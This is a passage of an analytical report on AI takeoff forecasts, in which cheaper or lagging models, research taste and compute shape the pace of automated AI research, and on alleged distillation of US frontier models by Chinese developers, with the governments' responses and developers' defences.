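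With the parameters Daniel Kokotajlo chose for the takeoff model in August 2026, research taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch index. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with the 4.6 points they had measured and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
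| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They describe these results as naive extrapolations. The change assumes that the recent trend continues throughout the forecast, and that the parts of taste TasteVal can't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. It also assumes that taste improves at the same rate in frontier research as on one chip with quick, clean scoring. The interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's 8, so the measurement is compatible with no increase. Before GPT-5.2, taste took 15.7 points to double, and using that rate would presumably have lowered the chance below 51 percent.

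A constant lag would not change the 88 percent figure, because the singularity depends on how fast taste grows, and if a model always has 40 percent of the frontier model's taste, its taste grows just as fast. Research would still be slower throughout. If experiments count for 70 percent, as in the earlier example, a 2.5-fold loss of taste cuts the pace roughly in half before counting any extra copies, so takeoff would last about twice as long.

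The answer changes if the cheaper model's taste improves more slowly than the frontier model's. If the cheaper model's taste doubled every 8 points and the frontier model's every 4.6, a developer that ran all its research on the cheaper model would be back at about 51 percent. TasteVal left out the cheaper lines of closed families, so nobody yet knows whether the gap is steady or widening.

### When extra copies are worth nothing

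In February 2026, the researcher Thomas Kwa published a much simpler forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its equations are

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1−β)

*f* = σ( *v* · (log(*CS*) − log *E*) )

where *S* is software efficiency, *S*′ its rate of improvement, *L* human labour, *C* compute and *f* the share of research tasks that AI can do. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. Human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so halving that share doubles the people available for each remaining task.

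The equations have no term for the number of AI copies. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so much faster than people that it never holds up the work, so ten times as many automated researchers would not speed up research. He also doesn't model research taste as a separate skill. The AI enters the equations only through *CS*, which he calls "the effective compute of the best AI", so in effect he assumes that the frontier model does the research.

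The forecast therefore gives a developer no reason to switch to a cheaper model, except to free some compute. It also implies that using a slightly older model does almost no harm. Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at the forecast's starting rates. With the middle value of Kwa's range for *v*, a model four months behind would do 43 percent of tasks when the frontier model did 50 percent, and 98.7 percent when the frontier model did 99 percent. In the second case, the human share of tasks would be about a third larger, but research output would fall by only about 6 percent because labour has so little weight in the first equation.

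This result depends on AI labour being plentiful. A developer whose agents were queuing for chips would value the extra copies, and one whose agents wasted experiments would care much more about the lag. Kwa says the forecast suits the period before AI surpasses the best researchers. He adds that takeoff could be faster if superhuman research taste made research much more efficient.

### The exchange rate between copies and quality

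Cunningham and colleagues are the only ones of these forecasters who set a price at which copies and quality trade. They write the labour of AI researchers as

*C*^γ · *K*

where *K* is the compute used to run them and *C* is their capability, defined as *e* raised to the model's score on the Epoch index. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute against running compute imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3.

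At 15 points a year, a model four months behind the frontier is 5 points behind. With the same number of copies, it supplies *e*^(−5γ) times as much labour as the frontier model, which is 47 percent at the low end of the range for γ and 22 percent at the high end. The developer therefore needs 2.1 to 4.5 times as many copies to get the same labour. A model that costs a fifth as much meets this requirement across the whole range, and would break even at a lag of between four and nine months, depending on γ. But this exchange rate between capability and copies applies only to labour, and Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work.

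Their main question is whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in people or chips. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, which they put at about 1;
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the index, which is the quantity they know least about;
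- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, which they put at about 6.5.

For progress to be self-sustaining, each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. To roughly estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with a recent Claude model. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, and they think even that is probably too high. On this estimate progress is not yet self-sustaining, although they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

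Jaffe and Sherburn add taste as another source of research effort. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiments about 15 percent more productive, since ln 2/4.6 is 0.151. The full condition becomes

γ · *S*ₖ + 0.151 · *S*ₑ > 0.154

where *S*ₖ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and *S*ₑ the share that goes on the experiments they direct. If AI does all the research, the shares add up to 1. Taste alone then falls just short of the threshold, so the AI researchers' labour has to supply a little extra. It does so when γ is above about 0.21, for almost any split of the money.

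The requirement that no money goes to people is strong. If a third of spending still pays human researchers, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range for γ, and it fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that Cunningham and colleagues' γ doesn't already include some of the gain from better taste. If it does, they count that part of the gain twice.

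A constant lag doesn't change this threshold either, because the condition compares rates of improvement, but a slower rate of improvement would raise it. If a fully automated developer spends 80 percent on experiments and 20 percent on researchers, and taste doubles every 4.6 points, progress sustains itself when γ is above 0.17, which is near the bottom of the range. If the researchers ran on cheaper models whose taste doubled every 6 points, γ would have to be above 0.31, which is outside the range.

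Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a feedback loop can stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI becomes extremely good at that one, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and least with questions like how to design a new kind of model. Cheap models are best suited to the checkable work, so a developer that relied on them alone might progress quickly at first and then stall on the work that is hard to check.

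The value of a cheaper model depends largely on the share of compute used to run AI researchers, and that share is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli objects to forecasts that assume enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single measure of research input with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that the frontier model can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. A cheaper model raises efficiency, but running more copies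 of it doesn't make it able to do tasks that are too hard for it.

A software intelligence explosion then requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency alone leaves people as the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. Capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. The two conditions are

efficiency growth / growth in research labour > 1

*k* · *s* · *g* / ((1 − σ) · growth in research labour) > 1

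where *g* is the growth rate of the time horizon, *s* the part of it that comes from better software, *k* a number that describes how research work divides between short and long tasks, and σ how easily a developer can replace one task with another. Tadepalli's best estimates give 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Allowing for uncertainty in each input, both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent.

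If he is right that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, making models cheaper to run matters more to takeoff than most forecasts suggest. Among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, 85 percent produce an explosion, while none do among the fifth with the slowest. But a distilled model that costs a fifth as much raises efficiency only once, so distillation helps to sustain an explosion only if each new round brings another large saving.

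The forecast also gives a reason not to use a cheaper model for everything. Tadepalli estimates that the time horizon grows by 1.93 log points a year, so a model four months behind has a horizon about half as long as the frontier model's. With his value of 1.31 for *k*, the older model leaves about 2.3 times as much of the work undone. If the frontier model could do 90 percent of research work, the older one could do 77 percent, and the difference, 13 percent of the work, would have to go to the frontier model or to people.

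This account has two gaps. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs researchers, so he can't show what happens when experiments are short of chips, which is when poor taste does the most damage. He also assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task, so the students would beat Radford at any task they could do. He considers that assumption more plausible for one task than for research as a whole.

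### Lags that stay fixed while progress speeds up

Across these forecasts, a lag that always costs the same factor mostly slows research or postpones a milestone.

| Forecast | How cheaper models appear | Effect of a steady four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | No separate place | Somewhat fewer tasks automated |
| Eth and Davidson | Falling cost of running the frontier system | A longer wait for large numbers of copies |
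| Davidson and Houlden | Merged into one software level | Slower progress, same test for acceleration |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Part of the milestone definitions | Later milestones |
| AI Futures Project | No separate place, but taste is its own skill | Slower takeoff, same chance of a taste-only singularity |
| METR | None, and extra copies add nothing | About 6% less research output at high automation |
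| Cunningham and colleagues | More copies can replace capability at a set rate | Same threshold, and a gain in labour if the model is cheap enough |
| Tadepalli | Higher efficiency on tasks within reach | About 2.3 times as much work beyond the model's reach |

A four-month lag matters more as progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 percent likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. At three times the recent pace, four months would bring a year's worth of progress, so the cheaper model would have a tenth of the frontier model's effective compute instead of a little under half. If taste also improved three times as fast, doubling every month, the cheaper model would need 16 times as much experiment compute instead of 2.5 times as much.

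A fixed lag also prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, which several of these forecasts allow in principle because each improvement immediately speeds up the next. If the automated researchers always run on a model at least four months old, nothing discovered in the past four months can make them better at their work. Progress over any four months is then limited by what the developer had at the start, though it can still accelerate enormously from one period to the next.

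The lag might shrink as research speeds up, since automated researchers could work on distillation as well as new frontier models. But distillation takes chips and time. Eth and Davidson face the same problem with the training time of each new frontier model. They argue that better algorithms could shorten training runs, and Davidson and Houlden simulate developers using part of their software progress to do this. A forecast could model distillation the same way, by assuming that a share of progress goes toward keeping the lag short.

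Anthropic's 14-day wait on new frontier models is a real example of a lag fixed in calendar time. If research taste doubles every 3.0 months, making up for a two-week delay takes about 11 percent more experiment compute. If taste improved three times as fast, it would take about 38 percent more, so the same rule would slow research more in a takeoff than it does now.

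## Distillation by developers behind the frontier

A developer behind the frontier has to distill a rival's model using only what the rival lets customers see, whereas a company that owns a frontier model can distill it at any time.

### What a rival's public model gives away

A customer can save a model's answers, its code, the commands it issues as an agent and any reasoning the developer displays. That is enough to train a student on the teacher's text, but not for on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's token probabilities.

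A follower can get coarser scores by asking for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says distillers also have Claude write the tens of thousands of practice tasks that such training needs. Grades could pass on more than coding skill, since Gu and colleagues' student models learned another model's taste in research ideas from its ratings.

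Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning to make the model harder to copy. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek each obtained some of this reasoning.

A follower still can't reach the leader's internal tools, records of past experiments or staff-only models. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

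Copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. The Chinese company MiniMax was running a distillation campaign against Anthropic when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Most of a follower's delay must therefore come from collecting text, training and testing.

### Research ability or the skills customers ask for

The skills that Anthropic says its rivals wanted are mostly those needed to implement research. They include coding, tool use, data analysis and, in Alibaba's case, software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic's lists don't mention choosing experiments or interpreting results.

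That may only reflect what the companies asked for. A public model will also answer research questions, and planning can be distilled like other skills. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for coordinating coding agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the paper as part of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

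A developer behind the frontier that asked a leader's model for research decisions would get the model's choices and perhaps its reasons, but not the results of acting on them. Pan and colleagues' small model improved because its training data recorded which direction had worked. The developer would have to run the experiments on its own chips to get that information, while the leader already has a large archive of past experiments.

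Anthropic argues that distillation passes on abilities beyond those the requests cover, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. In its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects. If so, some research judgment might carry over too. But the September report gives no figures for this finding, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the danger. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that broad imitation of ChatGPT passed on its style but little of its knowledge.

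A follower can also use the rival's model directly as a researcher instead of training its own model on the rival's outputs. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments and advance research on model design. Alibaba gets Claude's full research ability this way and doesn't have to supply the chips it runs on.

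### What the developers allege

Anthropic measures the campaigns in exchanges, each presumably one request and Claude's reply. The Zhipu figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which summarizes the September report, and the others come directly from Anthropic.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
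| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

The September report also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the account data behind that judgment.

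The counts show how much text a company could have collected, not how much its models learned. An agent can make dozens of requests in one task, so 151 million exchanges may represent far fewer complete examples. But good distillation doesn't need that many exchanges. DeepSeek trained its Qwen students on about 800,000 samples of R1's reasoning, and Anthropic says it found large gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

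In February, OpenAI also told the US House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On September 30, it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, the US government's most detailed account of this distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy and said it had been going on since at least late 2024.

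According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek's campaign helped train its V3 and R1 models, and its targets included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. R1 came out in January 2025, months before either target, so those two models can have helped only with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model. Infobae describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up because the defences were too strong. If that is the case Anthropic meant, its report conflicts with the agencies' claim about Moonshot.

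### Replies and government action

The day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in a Chinese state newspaper).

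The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the US agencies don't dispute this. Khaleej Times notes that it is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting on theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

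Washington moved from warnings towards restrictions on chips:

- **April 23:** a White House memo accused mainly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, as Security Management reported.
- **June:** the government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. It did not follow through, according to Lawfare.
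- **July 23:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.
- **September 8:** the joint advisory recommended that developers give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them.
- **November 16:** the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. It took effect three days later.

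*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. The November rule limits the chips that a follower can use to train on what it collects, but it doesn't regulate distillation.

The developers' own defences may have had a more direct effect. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that the amount of data distillers harvest had fallen by 90 to 99 percent. The estimate rests on early evidence, and some of the fall could come from distillers getting better at hiding, since a company can count only the extraction it recognises.

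### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the accused companies publish their models' parameters, so the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is a rough guide to how far behind these companies are. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against generalising from that result.

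The lag may be a little longer on research taste. On TasteVal, GLM 5.3 was about six months behind and Kimi K3 about seven. An extra two or three months would be consistent with distillation passing on judgment less well than other skills, but the estimates are too uncertain to show this.

None of these lags measures the effect of distillation, because a short lag could come from copying, good research or both. They also compare open-weight models with models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead the best developers have in-house.

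### How much of the catching up comes from distillation

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position between these in a February statement, saying that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models.

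Each side has an interest in its answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that rapid Chinese progress makes the controls look ineffective only to people who overlook distillation. Chinese companies would rather credit their progress to their own research.

The companies' technical reports show that they do research of their own. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes how Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash by merging specialist models into one. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to learn from its own earlier versions and recover skills that had weakened during reinforcement learning. These methods require the teacher to score each token, so the teachers must be the developer's own models. Copying could still have happened at an earlier stage, since a specialist could have started from a model trained on Claude's text.

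To measure the effect of distillation, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the rival's text, and the accused companies have little reason to publish that comparison. The closest evidence is from DeepSeek, which found that a model distilled from R1 far outscored one of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. But the distilled model was small and learned from its own developer's larger model, so a company's flagship may depend much less on a teacher.

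The new defences against distillation give cruder evidence of how much developers gain from it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the work told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot has reportedly turned to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Companies that gained little from distillation wouldn't look for other models to distil.

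Yet on November 23 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests support the claim, Zhipu can still improve its models a good deal while relying less on American ones.

If open-weight models fall further behind the frontier during 2027, the cause will be hard to identify, because the chip rule took effect about five weeks after Anthropic announced its defences. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The forecast suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on compute as well as on distillation.

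Distilled answers and chips are hard to separate as inputs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and train on it many times, so it helps them get more out of scarce chips. Anthropic points out that collecting and using answers on this scale also takes advanced chips. Both can be true, and a developer with more chips could distill more as well as train more.

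### Whether a distilled model could close the gap

Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 warned in 2024 that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. The scaling laws for pretraining support this concern, because under them even a student of unlimited size and data ends up with its teacher's error.

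A student model can keep improving after distillation. Skywork-OR1 considerably improved one of R1's students with more reinforcement learning, without making it larger. If a distilled model is good enough to do AI research, a follower could also use it to find improvements that didn't come from a teacher, and would then depend less on the leader's next release.

But the follower would do this research with fewer chips. Suppose it has a fifth of the leader's compute, and both companies split their compute between researchers and experiments in the same way. The earlier formula for research progress, which raises the number of copies to the power of 0.5, gives the follower's pace relative to the leader's. If research taste keeps doubling every three months, a follower four months behind has about 40% of the leader's taste.

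| Follower's automated researchers | Pace if labour's exponent is 0.5 | Pace if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| As good and as expensive to run as the leader's | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 times less taste, same running cost | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 times less taste, a tenth of the running cost | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Even with an equally good model, the follower works at less than a third of the leader's pace, so the shortage of chips slows it more than the loss of research taste does. A much cheaper model makes up for some or all of the lost taste, but not for the shortage of chips. To keep up using the cheaper model, the follower would need about 86 percent of the leader's compute if labour's exponent is 0.5, and 1.4 times the leader's compute if it is 0.3.

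The table also shows why using a rival's public model as a researcher could help a follower more than distilling it. At the same running cost, moving from the second row to the first makes research 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. If the model's owner supplies the chips, the follower can also use all of its own chips for experiments.

The formula leaves out a follower's main advantage, which is that others have already solved the problems it works on. Published papers describe some of the methods, and a rival's product shows that a result is possible. Knowing that a result was possible was apparently enough of a hint for two older models to prove one of Astra's mathematical results. This advantage helps a follower keep the gap from widening, but it shrinks as the follower catches up. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to make new discoveries faster with fewer chips.

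The November rule makes that harder. A data centre outside China now needs a licence to obtain advanced American chips if it will give a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a human-speed researcher needs a fifth of an H100, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, 150 of those 750 chips could run 750 copies. The other 600 could complete about 360 experiments a day at 40 chip-hours each, the amount TasteVal allows for a whole task.

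That is plenty for research on small models, but OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as many chips at the end of 2025. A method that works on one chip may fail in a large training run, and the follower could test few ideas at that scale. Chinese companies also have other chips at home, and a licence could allow them more abroad, so their total supply could exceed the threshold.

A distilled model is more likely to keep a follower from falling further behind the leader than to close the gap. The follower's chances of catching up improve if research depends more on good ideas tested at small scale, or if the leader slows down. They get worse if the leader's automated researchers run on a model that nobody else can copy.

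### Keeping the best model in-house

A leader that sells its best model lets rivals start learning from it within a day. If the leader uses the model for three months before selling it, and open-weight models trail the public frontier by four months, followers are seven months behind the model that does the leader's research. With research taste doubling every three months, the followers' experiment compute is worth about a fifth as much as the leader's, chip for chip, instead of the two-fifths it would be worth if they were only four months behind.

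This lead comes from using the better model in research, so it would exist even without distillation. Secrecy also prevents followers from distilling the better model, but that may matter less. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, teachers larger than the student brought no extra gains, so a follower whose model is no larger than the best public one might lose little by not being able to distill a larger private one. However, those students had at most 14 billion parameters, and GLM-5.5 is planned to have about 200 times as many.

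A leader that keeps a model in-house gives up customer revenue that would help buy chips. It can recover some of that revenue by selling a cheaper model distilled from the private one. Followers would then learn from the student, and its text would not teach them any skill it had lost, such as research taste. They could still learn the skills that customers pay for, which are mostly the ones Anthropic says its rivals have been collecting.

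A developer gives up less by hiding a public model's reasoning than by keeping the whole model private. In The Straits Times article *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of Claude's reasoning tokens than before, and that its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate cases. Developers behind the frontier can still save the model's answers, but these contain less of the judgment behind a decision than the reasoning does.

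Neither measure does much if another company sells a model that is nearly as good. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta shows how quickly a developer can start distilling from a different company's models. A single leader can hide its own methods and judgment, but it can withhold a general level of ability only if every other developer near the frontier does too. It can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, whatever its rivals sell.
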